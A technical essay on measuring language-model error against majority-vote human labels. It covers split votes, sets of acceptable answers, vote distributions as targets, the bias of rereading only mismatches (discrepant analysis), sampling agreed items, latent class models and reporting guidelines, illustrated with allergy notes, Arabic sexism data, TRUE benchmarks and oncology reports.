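Dropping the split notes would cut the measured error from 11% to 5% without changing the model. But the model will be used on notes like these, and some of them have a definite answer that matters to a patient. It is better to keep both groups and report the error rate for each. Reporting both rates also lets readers adjust the total to their own data. If only 10% of a hospital's notes would split reviewers, and the two rates stay the same, the expected measured error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%.

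Reviewers may also split more often on one label than on the other. In the Arabic dataset, 43% of the comments with a "sexist" majority came from a split vote, compared with 28% of those with a "not sexist" majority. Keeping only unanimous comments would lower the share of sexist ones from 42% to 37%, and the sexist comments that remained would mostly be blatant. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention an earlier dataset of Algerian comments whose creators kept only the unanimous ones.

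### Conversations rated by five people

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports enough votes per comparison to distinguish several levels of agreement. Professional writers composed dialogues on everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription, and language models proposed a next turn at each point in the dialogues. Five people independently compared each proposal with the writer's own next turn, without knowing which was which. They rated how closely the two matched in content and style, and whether the proposal was a reasonable reply. The resulting dataset, UPHELD, has 30,715 sets of five ratings. All five people agreed in only about a quarter of cases.

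Subasic and colleagues also had a language model act as a judge, and measured how well it agreed with the score that most people had chosen:

| | Two of five people agreed | Three or four agreed | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge using a five-point scale** | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| **Judge answering yes or no** | 0.755 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

They take this as evidence that human disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. We'd also expect it if the winning score on a divided item were partly luck. Some of the contrast may come from the dataset's control items, which included random replies and rewordings of the writer's own turn. People agreed most on these, and a judge should find them easy too. But human disagreement can't explain everything, because on the five-point scale the judge's agreement was only 0.63 even when all five people chose the same score.

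In the same data, the correlation between the yes/no judge and the human content ratings was 0.33 over all turns and 0.83 over those with full agreement. A paper that reported only the filtered figure would greatly overstate how well the judge matches human ratings over all turns.

### Sexism in Arabic comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga found a similar pattern with three reviewers per comment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two Arabic encoders that they had trained on majority labels were wrong on 30% to 45% of split comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones, depending on the model and the dialect. But four smaller language models built for Arabic labelled so many harmless comments as sexist that, on the Egyptian comments, their error rates were about as high on unanimous items as on split ones.

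Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that a randomly chosen member of the panel also disagrees with a two-to-one majority a third of the time. They conclude that much of the models' measured error on split comments coincides with genuine disagreement. For example, they examined 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women, which at least one model had called sexist but the majority of reviewers had voted "not sexist". One of the three reviewers had also voted "sexist" on 14 of these comments.

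The comments that reviewers labelled unanimously matter just as much for judging the models. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra and the better encoder had similar F1 scores, 0.80 and 0.77, but GPT-5.6 Terra called too many comments sexist, while the encoders missed sexism that contained no obvious insult. Bazaid and Zubiaga looked at 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly called sexist and both encoders had labelled correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as a comment that the hijab is an obligation. All three reviewers had labelled 23 of the 35 "not sexist", so reviewer disagreement doesn't explain those errors. Reviewers from another community might still have agreed with the model, since each panel consisted of two men and one woman aged 20 to 31 from a single country.

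### One correct label

Evaluators disagree about what to do with the disagreements that remain. The traditional position is that each item has one correct label, so a split vote is a reason to improve the rules and adjudicate. This suits questions of fact and tasks where somebody has the authority to set the definition. For example, a hospital can decide whether nausea from codeine belongs in the allergy field, and its software then needs a yes or no. Better rules can also produce large gains, as they did for the research assistants in Cheng and colleagues' study who had helped refine their guidelines.

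Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual practice assumes a ground truth exists and ignores real variation in how people label the same text. That variation may arise because the judgment is subjective or because several answers are plausible. If there is no ground truth, an adjudicator who overrules three reviewers is only adding a fourth opinion.

Reviewers following a stricter rule can also agree while answering the wrong question. Guerdan and colleagues imagine guidelines under which a comment counts as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every reviewer could apply this rule identically, but a poor list would still make the evaluation misleading. So when a stricter rule raises agreement, the evaluator should check that it still measures what the task was meant to measure.

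### Several acceptable labels

In 2024, Guerdan and colleagues proposed giving each item a set of valid responses, containing every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. A model's answer counts as correct if it is in the set. For the remark about William, the set would contain both yes and no. Under this definition, scoring against a single label underestimates a model's performance, and the underestimate grows with the share of items that have several valid answers.

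Finding the valid answers for every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest calculating a range instead. In the example with 110 mismatches, suppose the evaluator knows only that up to 200 of the 1,000 notes have two acceptable answers. All 110 mismatches could be among those notes, so the model's error rate is between 0% and 11%. If the evaluator also knows that only the 200 split notes can have two acceptable answers, the 40 mismatches on unanimous notes remain errors, and the range narrows to 4% to 11%. Both ranges assume that the vote is right wherever there is only one acceptable answer.

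The main objection to accepting either answer is that it can be too generous. If both "yes" and "no" count as correct, a model that answered at random would be scored as correct on all 200 split notes. A split vote also doesn't prove that both answers are acceptable. If one reviewer found "rash with penicillin" and two missed it, "no" is still wrong.

A more reliable way to find the acceptable answers is to ask reviewers to mark every answer they consider reasonable. An ordinary vote can't replace this, because groups with different views can produce the same result. Suppose that, of 100 reviewers, 30 accept only yes, 30 accept only no and 40 find both reasonable. If the form allows one answer and those 40 all choose no to be cautious, the vote is 30 yes to 70 no. A group in which 30 accept only yes and 70 accept only no would produce the same vote, but only 30 of its members would accept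 a yes, compared with 70 in the first group. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) prove that even error-free votes can't distinguish such cases unless the form offers an option for each combination of answers, such as "both are reasonable".

This becomes a problem for scoring when people and models settle their doubts differently. If people who find both yes and no reasonable tend to choose no, and a model tends to choose yes, the model is marked wrong for answers that most reviewers would accept. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, a model judge chosen by its agreement with single-answer ratings performed 31% worse than one chosen with sets of reasonable answers.

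Which model performs best can depend on information that evaluators rarely collect. In the first version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared five older models on a dataset of online comments, for which each reviewer had given only one answer per comment. They therefore had to assume what share of the reviewers who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the decisions closest to the reviewers' when they assumed 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when they assumed 30% or more.

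Accepting several labels works well for texts with more than one defensible reading, if someone has checked the readings. It works poorly when a wrong answer is dangerous and a more careful rule could determine which label is correct.

### The distribution of votes as the target

A third position is to ask the model to predict how reviewers will divide, instead of choosing one label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition built on this idea, the third in a series called Learning with Disagreements. Entrants predicted the share of reviewers who chose each label in one task and each reviewer's answer in the other, and neither task was scored against a majority label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models examples of labelled texts and found that the models could effectively predict individual reviewers' answers. Combining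 these predictions also gave competitive estimates of the share of reviewers choosing each label.

One of the competition's measures is the Manhattan distance, which for a yes/no item is:

distance = 2 × |predicted share of yes − observed share of yes|

The distance between a prediction and the reviewers' split ranges from 0 to 2. If two of three reviewers say yes, a prediction of 60% yes has a distance of 0.13, and a prediction of 100% yes has a distance of 0.67. The 100% prediction matches the majority vote exactly but leaves out the dissenting vote.

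Such scores need more reviewers than most projects can afford. With three reviewers, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. On notes that divide the population 60/40, a model that always predicts 60% has an average distance of 0.46, because panels of three vary so much. A model that always predicts 67% does slightly better, at 0.42, although its prediction is further from the true share.

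Guerdan and colleagues make the more basic objection that treating the distribution of reviewers' answers as a target assumes that the reviewers resemble the people who will use the system and that their answers contain no errors. A reviewer who stopped reading before the nurse's entry would be counted as holding a minority opinion, and a model would score better by predicting that mistake.

In the Arabic study, Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained versions of the two encoders on the share of "sexist" votes instead of the majority label. In most comparisons, the models' predictions moved closer to the reviewers' votes on split comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models had become less certain in general without learning which comments divide people. Given one split and one unanimous comment, even the best model picked out the split one only 67% of the time, compared with 50%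 for guessing.

The distribution of reviewers' answers is a sensible target for judgments that divide a community, such as offensiveness and helpfulness, if the evaluator can recruit enough reviewers from that community. It makes little sense for a drug allergy, because a doctor can't act on knowing that 60% of reviewers would find one in the text.

Whether the target is the majority label or the distribution of votes can change which system ranks first. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six reviewers per tweet. The team that ranked highest against the majority labels ranked 14th to 16th against the distribution of votes. An evaluator should therefore choose the target before seeing any results, based on what the system is for.

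## Checking the items on which model and vote agree

The adjudicators who reread the 120 mismatches among the allergy notes found that the model was wrong in 72 and the vote in 48. The model's true error rate is therefore 7.2% only if it made no mistakes on the 880 matching notes, which nobody has reread.

### Why rereading only the mismatches favours the model

When adjudicators reread a note on which the model and the vote disagree, they either confirm the model's error, which leaves its error count unchanged, or decide that the vote was wrong and the model right, which lowers the count by one. Rereading these notes can never raise the count, because the model's other errors are all in notes on which it agrees with the vote.

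Adjudicating the disagreements lowers the model's measured error even if the adjudication is worthless. The FDA points out that settling them by flipping a coin would also improve the apparent agreement. On the allergy notes, coin flips would settle about 60 of the 120 disagreements in the model's favor and cut its measured error from 12% to 6%.

If the adjudicators are always right, the corrected figure is lower than the model's true error rate, m, by s, the share of notes on which the model and the vote are both wrong.

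### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers argued about this problem in the 1990s. New tests that copied and detected the DNA of *Chlamydia* bacteria could find infections that the older reference method of growing the bacteria in a laboratory had missed, but these counted as false alarms. Researchers therefore ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed, changed the reference wherever the third test contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. They called this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

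Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity were too high, even if the third test was perfect. A perfect third test corrects any error in the samples it is used on, but it is never used on samples where the first two tests made the same mistake. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, also found that the bias is usually upward.

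An imperfect reference usually makes a good test look worse than it is, sometimes much worse. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test with a true sensitivity of 98% that would appear to have a sensitivity of 67.1%. This gave discrepant analysis a reasonable defence, because its upward bias might roughly cancel the downward bias from reference errors and leave a more accurate estimate. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that either the original or the revised estimate can be closer to the truth, depending on the case.

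For yes/no items, rereading the mismatches brings the estimate of the model's overall error closer to the truth if the model repeats fewer than a third of the vote's mistakes, and takes it further away if the model repeats more. If the vote is wrong on a share r of all items, and the model repeats its mistake on a share s, the original measured error is r − 2s above the model's true error and the revised figure is s below it. The revised figure is therefore closer when s is less than a third of r.

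In an example from the FDA's guidance, a new test and an imperfect comparison method disagreed on nine of 220 people. A perfect third test showed that the new test was right about eight of the nine, but both methods were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed.

| How the new test's errors are counted | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Against the comparison method | 9 | 4.1% |
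| After resolving only the disagreements | 1 | 0.5% |
| Against the truth for everybody | 8 | 3.6% |

The original figure was nearly right, but the revised one was far too low. The comparison method was wrong about 15 people, and the new test made the same error on seven of them.

The FDA held an expert meeting on discrepant results in February 1998. In its 2007 guidance, it rejects discrepant analysis as "a more complicated wrong solution" and says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference and report that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

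The mismatches are enough to determine whether the model or the vote is right more often. An error they share adds one to each side's count, so the difference stays the same. The allergy model made 72 − 48 = 24 more errors than the vote, however many errors the two share. The mismatches alone don't give either side's total number of errors, because they exclude the shared ones.

### Sampling the matching notes

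For an unbiased estimate, the FDA requires that the third test be a reference standard itself and that it be used on at least some of the cases where the first two tests agree. For the allergy notes, the adjudicators must therefore be more reliable than the vote and must read some of the 880 matching notes.

Suppose the evaluator picks 220 of the 880 matching notes at random and gives them to the adjudicators under the same rules as the 120 mismatches. Ideally, the evaluator shuffles the two groups together from the start, so that the adjudicators can't tell which notes matched. Adjudicators who know that three reviewers and a model all agreed on a note will be reluctant to contradict them.

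The adjudicators find that the model and the vote were both wrong on four of the 220. The sample is a quarter of the matching notes, so the estimate for all 880 is 4 × 4 = 16 shared errors. This is enough to fill in all four outcomes:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 864 | 48 |
| **Model wrong** | 72 | 16 |

The model's true error is (72 + 16) / 1,000 = 8.8%, and the vote's is (48 + 16) / 1,000 = 6.4%. The formula for the measured error, d = m + r − 2s, gives 8.8% + 6.4% − 3.2% = 12%, the figure the evaluator started with. This check can catch arithmetic mistakes but not a wrong verdict, because the formula holds for any division of the notes into these four groups.

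In this example, the defenders of discrepant analysis would have been right. The model repeated a quarter of the vote's 64 mistakes, so the revised figure of 7.2% is closer to 8.8% than the original 12% is. But the evaluator could learn this only by checking the notes on which the model and the vote agreed.

### How much four errors can prove

Four is a small number, and another random 220 notes might have contained one shared error or eight. The exact binomial method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 220 of roughly 0.5% to 4.6%. On 880 notes, that is between about 4 and 40 shared errors:

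| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared errors** | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| **Model's true error** | 7.6% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| **Vote's true error** | 5.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% |

The real interval is slightly narrower, because the sample covers a quarter of all the matching notes. Even at the high end of the interval, the model's error rate is below the measured 12%, so the vote very probably made this model look worse than it is on these notes. But the interval accounts only for chance in choosing the 220 notes and assumes that every verdict was right.

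Wrong verdicts distort the estimate more here than among the mismatches. Nearly all the matching notes have the right answer, so the adjudicators have many chances to raise a false alarm and few to find a real error. If they wrongly reject the agreed answer on just 1% of the notes, they add about two false shared errors to the four real ones, and the estimate for the whole set rises from 16 to about 25. A further adjudicator should confirm each supposed shared error, which takes little time when there are only a handful. Missed errors are harder to fix. If the adjudicators also stop reading before the end of a long medication table, they will accept the same wrong answers that the reviewers and the model gave.

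### Choosing the sample size

Before drawing the sample, the evaluator should decide how precise the model's error rate has to be. Let p be the expected share of matching notes with a shared error, w the share of all notes that match, and h the margin the evaluator will accept on the model's true error. For a 95% interval, the first approximation is:

n₀ = 3.84 × p(1 − p) × w² / h²

When the evaluator draws from a limited number N of matching notes, fewer are enough:

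n = n₀ / (1 + n₀ / N)

For the allergy notes, w is 0.88 and N is 880. With a guess of 2% for p, the numbers are:

| Margin on the model's true error | Matching notes to reread |
|---|---|
| ±2 points | about 125 |
| ±1 point | about 350 |
| ±0.5 points | about 640 |

Halving the margin from two points to one nearly triples the number of notes to read. The formula becomes unreliable when the sample is expected to contain fewer than about five shared errors, so the first row is only a rough guide. An evaluator who has no idea of p can get a first guess from a pilot of 50 or 100 notes, and those notes can count towards the final sample.

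A sample of n notes with no shared errors doesn't prove that there are none, but it puts the upper limit on their rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 220 such notes, the limit is 1.4%, or 12 of the 880.

Some matching notes are more likely than others to be wrong, especially those on which the vote split two to one. The evaluator can check a larger share of these, provided that they estimate the errors in each group separately. Suppose 100 of the 880 matching notes had split votes. The adjudicators read all 100 and find six shared errors, then find one more in a random sample of 120 of the 780 unanimous notes. The estimated total is 6 + 1 × 780/120 = 12.5. Combining the groups and scaling up 7 errors in 220 notes to all 880 would wrongly give 28.

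Hawkins and colleagues derived estimates and standard errors for this kind of design. In their hypothetical example, a new test and an imperfect reference sort 3,000 specimens into four groups: both positive, both negative and the two kinds of disagreement. A perfect test then checks 200 specimens from each group. The new test's estimated sensitivity is about 95.6%, plus or minus 1.4 points, compared with 90% when measured against the imperfect reference. Comparing the new test directly with the perfect one would have taken about 1,450 perfect tests, instead of 800, to reach the same precision.

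Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are more cautious, and want further research on whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias when the third test is itself imperfect, as it usually is with text. A random sample would remove the bias if the adjudicators were perfect. Some bias will remain because they are fallible, but even a fallible check of the matching notes is better than assuming that all 880 are right.

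### Four datasets on factual consistency

Some studies of language models still correct only the mismatches. In one of the most detailed, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) drew 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a benchmark for judging whether a text is factually consistent with its source. A panel of two models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, answered every item under four differently worded prompts, and the panel's answer was the label with the highest average probability.

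Wherever the panel's answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the item independently. They saw the items in random order, without the original label or the panel's answer. They then discussed their disagreements, which raised their agreement from 75.7% to 93.2%. Of the labels they changed in discussion, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one researcher had spotted an inconsistency that the other had missed.

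| Dataset | What it contains | Panel differed from label | Label wrong | Wrong labels as a share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNBM** | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| **BEGIN** | Replies in conversations | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| **VitaminC** | Claims based on Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| **PAWS** | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Some of the errors are obvious. One VitaminC source states that the British government and the health service had set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital. The claim repeats this almost word for word but was labeled "inconsistent". When the panel's confidence was above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two thirds of the time.

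The label error rates of 6% to 21% are minimums for these samples, if the relabelling was correct. Nobody relabelled the items on which the panel and the original label agreed, so any errors there are missing from the count.

Only some of these figures describe majority votes. Nahum and colleagues report that three trained people labelled each item in MNBM and BEGIN, with the majority deciding. Five people judged the PAWS items. Most VitaminC labels came from how the dataset was made, with people writing claims to be true or false according to a given passage. The two datasets with an explicit three-person majority have the highest error rates, but that is weak evidence against voting because they contain different kinds of text and their labels began as answers to somewhat different questions. BEGIN's reviewers chose between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". TRUE later merged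 the last two into "inconsistent", and this change may explain some of the apparent errors.

Nahum and colleagues also collected a new majority vote, which was much less accurate than the old labels. Untrained Mechanical Turk workers labelled 400 of the items, with three workers per item. The researchers rejected 49% of the submissions for faults like copied or meaningless explanations, but the accepted answers still agreed little more than they would by chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.07. Of the items that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. The workers seem to have missed the inconsistencies in these items, so a unanimous vote did not ensure a correct label.

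### Did the correction favour the models that chose the items?

Nahum and colleagues scored nine models against the original labels and then against the corrected ones. They ranked them by AUC, here the probability that a model rates a consistent text above an inconsistent one. Six of the nine were:

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | AUC, original | AUC, corrected | Rank by AUC |
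|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** (on the panel) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd → 1st |
| **PaLM 2** (on the panel) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th → 3rd |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4th → 4th |
| **Mistral 7B v0.2** | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 9th → 9th |
| **NLI model** | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st → 2nd |
| **DeBERTa-v3** | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd → 8th |

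DeBERTa-v3 is a smaller model that the researchers had trained on other items from the same four datasets. The NLI model is a version of DeBERTa-v3 that had first been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The procedure could only raise the panel's measured accuracy, because a corrected label on a yes/no item is always the panel's own answer. The percentages in the table of datasets imply 84 corrections among the 640 items. A model that agreed with the panel on all 84 would gain 13 percentage points of accuracy, and one that agreed on half would gain nothing. GPT-4 gained ten points, so it must have given the panel's answer on nearly nine in ten of those items.

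This doesn't make the gain spurious. The researchers chose the new labels without seeing the panel's answers, and rejected the panel's answer on more than half of the mismatches. GPT-4o was not on the panel and gained nine points, though it may well make the same mistakes as GPT-4. Mistral 7B, from another company, gained six points.

The number of errors the panel shared with the original labels on the other 458 items is unknown. If GPT-4 always gave the panel's answer on those items, each shared error would also be an error by GPT-4, and 64 of them, or 14% of the 458, would erase the ten-point gain. That would be a high error rate for items on which the panel and the label agreed. At 5%, GPT-4's accuracy would be about 0.79, still well above 0.73. The gain is therefore probably real, though smaller than reported.

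Nahum and colleagues attribute DeBERTa-v3's fall to the faulty labels it had learned from. Too many items in its training data were labeled "inconsistent". On the test items with corrected labels, 58% of the right answers were "consistent", but the model gave that answer only 36% of the time. The choice of items may also have contributed, because it would never reveal a mistake that the panel shared with the original label but DeBERTa-v3 avoided. For DeBERTa-v3 to match GPT-4's accuracy, there would have to be about 32 such items, or 7% of the 458, with DeBERTa-v3 right and GPT-4 wrong on every one. That seems unlikely, because DeBERTa-v3 was trained on labels from the same source.

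GPT-4's first place on AUC is much less secure. It leads the NLI model by only 0.02, so a few shared errors could reverse the order. On accuracy, the NLI model is still ahead, 0.87 to 0.83.

The same problem affects a second experiment, in which Nahum and colleagues changed or removed training labels that the panel confidently rejected. The smaller models' performance improved by up to 4%. But changing the labels taught these models to answer like the panel, and every change to the test labels had also been towards the panel's answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from imitating the panel.

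Another comparison avoids the problem because experts had rated every item, whether or not a model disagreed. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries with separate ratings from experts and online workers. Nahum and colleagues treated the workers' ratings as the original labels and found that the combined ratings of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash correlated better with the experts' ratings than the workers' ratings did. This supports the claim that models can outperform poor labels, but it doesn't show how many errors remain in the four TRUE datasets. Reviewing about 100 of the 458 matching items, chosen at random and mixed in with the mismatches, would have given a first estimate.

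### Correcting for a known reference error

Sometimes nobody can reread the matching items, for example because a hospital has deleted the notes and kept only the labels. Statistical corrections then have to rely on an assumption instead.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven methods for correcting a test's results when the reference's sensitivity and specificity are already known, for example from an earlier study. For overall error, the simplest version is the earlier formula for independent errors, m = (d − r) / (1 − 2r). If the allergy evaluator knew from another source that the vote was wrong on 6.4% of notes, the corrected model error would be (0.12 − 0.064) / (1 − 0.128) = 6.4%.

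The true error rate in the example is 8.8%. If the model's and the vote's errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about four notes, but they were both wrong on 16. The correction gives a rate below the 7.2% established by the mismatches alone, so in this example it is less accurate than the biased review it is meant to replace.

One of the seven methods gives upper and lower limits instead of a single figure. Here, the earlier limits on the overall error, d − r and d + r, are 5.6% and 18.4%.

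### Latent class models

If the reference's error rate is also unknown, an evaluator can try to estimate the share of allergies and all the error rates together with a latent class model. Like Dawid and Skene's method for weighting reviewers, it treats the true label as hidden ("latent") and finds the values that best explain the observed answers.

Hui and Walter published an influential version for two tests in 1980. When the two tests are the language model and the vote, there are five unknowns: the share of notes with an allergy, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each test. One collection of notes yields four counts (both yes, both no and two kinds of mismatch), but they add up to a known total, so only three are independent, too few to determine five unknowns. Hui and Walter therefore added a second population in which the condition is more or less common. A second hospital adds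 three independent counts and only one unknown, its own share of allergies, which gives six independent counts for six unknowns.

The method assumes that both tests are equally accurate in the two hospitals and that their errors are independent among notes with the same true label. Hawkins and colleagues call the second assumption highly questionable in most cases.

Suppose each hospital has 1,000 notes, with 125 allergies in the first and 250 in the second. A fifth of the allergies are at the end of long tables, where both the model and the vote always miss them. Each independently misses 10% of the rest, and neither ever invents one. The counts are:

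| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both yes** | 81 | 162 |
| **Only the model yes** | 9 | 18 |
| **Only the vote yes** | 9 | 18 |
| **Both no** | 901 | 802 |

A latent class model that assumes independence fits these counts exactly if there are 100 allergies in the first hospital and 200 in the second, and the language model and the vote each miss 10% of them. In fact, each misses 28%. The mistake comes from classifying the allergies in the long tables as notes without an allergy, and it can't be detected from the counts.

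An evaluator who has kept the three reviewers' separate votes doesn't need a second hospital, because the three sets of answers provide seven facts from which to estimate the seven unknowns. Keeping the separate votes doesn't help if the reviewers all miss the same allergies.

Statisticians have built models that allow for dependent errors, but these need an assumption about the form of the dependence. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different forms of dependence can fit the same data well and still give different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Bayesian versions use outside information, such as expert opinion or results from earlier studies, and are only as reliable as that information. The FDA advises users of such models to report the results under a range of assumptions.

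Rereading even a few notes tests the independence assumption better than checking whether the latent class model fits well. If careful readers reread 200 of the 901 notes from the first hospital on which the language model and the majority vote both answered no, they would find about six missed allergies. The latent class model predicts that they would probably find none.

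## Reporting the error rate and judging one that others report

The evaluator of the allergy model could publish any of three error rates. The model differed from the majority vote on 12% of the notes. Rereading the mismatches lowered the estimated error rate to 7.2%, and rereading a sample of the matching notes raised it to 8.8%. All three figures come from the same notes and the same answers, so a reader who sees only one needs to know how the evaluator got it.

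### What to report

Each omission from a report makes a particular misreading possible:

| What to report | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Who the reviewers were and what instructions they had | That the model made a mistake, when it only used a different definition |
| How many votes decided a label, and what happened to ties | That the model raises false alarms, when the evaluator had turned every tie into "no allergy" |
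| Agreement before any discussion | That the task was clear-cut, when the reviewers had talked their way to agreement |
| Error by vote margin | That the average error also applies to notes that divide reviewers |
| The original score beside any revised one | That one model beats another, when only the first had its mismatches corrected |
| Who reread which items, and whether they knew the source of each answer | That an independent person confirmed the labels, when a reviewer had defended their own |
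| How many matching items somebody reread | That the model and the vote share no errors, when nobody had looked for any |

Agreement between reviewers can be much higher after they discuss the items than before. For the two researchers who relabelled items for Nahum and colleagues, discussion raised agreement by more than 17 points. Only the figure from before discussion shows how much people differ when they work alone.

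The most important details fit in an abstract. For the allergy notes, the evaluator could write:

> Three reviewers voted on 1,000 notes, and the model differed from the majority on 120 (12%). Two adjudicators who had not labelled the notes, and did not know which answer was the model's, reread these 120 and found the model wrong on 72. They also reread a random 220 of the 880 notes on which the model and the majority agreed, and found both wrong on four. We estimate the model's true error rate at 8.8% (95% interval 7.6% to 11.2%).

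If privacy rules allow it, the evaluator should also publish each reviewer's label for each note, even when the notes must stay secret. Readers can then try a different tie rule or separate the unanimous votes from the split ones.

### What the guidelines ask for

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for medical studies of language models. Under the checklist, authors should explain how people labelled the text and include the labelling guidelines with examples. They should also report how many annotators there were, their backgrounds, how much they agreed, and what share of the data more than one of them labelled.

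The checklist has no item on tie rules, vote margins, reporting the original score beside a revised one, or the number of matching items reread. It also doesn't specify that authors should measure agreement before discussion. An evaluator could therefore complete it and still publish only the 7.2%. Gallifant and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging a study's quality.

STARD-AI (2025) is a guideline for studies of how accurately AI makes diagnoses. It builds on STARD 2015, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* counts 18 new or modified items. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, the 2015 version already included items on which reference standard the researchers used, how they applied it, whether the test readers were blinded, and how they handled missing results.

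In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) reviewed AI for finding inflammation around the roots of teeth and compared STARD-AI with several related guidelines. They report that, under these guidelines, studies should state the reference method, the reason for choosing it, the number and qualifications of the annotators, and how much the annotators varied. None of the guidelines covers whether the reference came from information that the model did not have.

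This gap matters for dental X-rays, because a person and a model will both miss inflammation that the image doesn't show. In 33 of the 44 studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, people had labelled the same images that the model read. Alkhattab and Bokhary accept such labels if the researchers claim only to find what is visible in the image, and they want the result described as agreement with expert reading. Similarly, rereading a note can't support a claim about the patient, only about the note itself.

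Many papers omit even what the guidelines request. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology papers published between November 2022 and December 2024. Of the 47 that compared a model with human readers, only 20 mentioned whether the readers were blinded. Reporting did not improve after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist appeared online in July 2024, but this is weak evidence against the checklist because most papers published by December were probably already under way when it appeared.

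Older diagnostic research had similar gaps. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* covers 114 papers published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% included a table of the test's results against the reference standard's, which readers need to recalculate recall or precision.

### German oncology reports

Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) reported enough detail in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* to show how much one of their conclusions depends on the reference. They tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on 300 German scan reports from a Swiss hospital. One task was to decide, for each relevant part of the body, whether the report described a metastasis (cancer that has spread there). The other was to classify the response to treatment, for example as stable or progressing disease.

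The study set its reference labels by adjudication rather than majority vote. Two coders, drawn from medical students and doctors, labelled each report independently. If they agreed, their answer became the reference, and if they disagreed, a senior oncologist decided. Across all 400 reports, including 100 used to develop the prompts, the coders agreed on 96.6% of the metastasis labels but only 76.2% of the response labels.

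Passweg and colleagues wanted to know whether the models were noninferior to the coders, meaning at most slightly less accurate. Researchers who run a noninferiority test first choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, here five percentage points. They then calculate a confidence interval for the model's accuracy minus the people's. The model passes only if the whole interval lies above −5. The results for the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b, were:

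| Task | Coders | Model | Difference in points (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Metastasis** | 98.4% | 97.6% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) | Passed |
| **Treatment response** | 86.0% | 78.3% | −7.7 (−11.6 to −3.8) | Failed |

Failing the test doesn't prove that the model's shortfall exceeds five points. On treatment response, the interval includes shortfalls as small as 3.8. The other four models' intervals lay entirely below −5, so they clearly fell short by more than the margin allowed, at least against this reference.

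Two senior oncologists then reviewed the mismatches between gpt-oss:120b and the reference without knowing the source of each answer. They upheld the reference in 48 of 64 cases for metastasis and 50 of 64 for treatment response. When Passweg and colleagues scored the treatment response task against the revised labels, the model passed.

Even if all 14 changed labels now matched the model's answer, its accuracy would rise by only 4.7 points, to about 83%. That is still three points below the coders' original 86%, and with an interval of about the same width, the model would still fail. For the model to pass, the coders' measured accuracy also had to fall by roughly two points, which probably happened because the coders had given many of the answers that the oncologists rejected.

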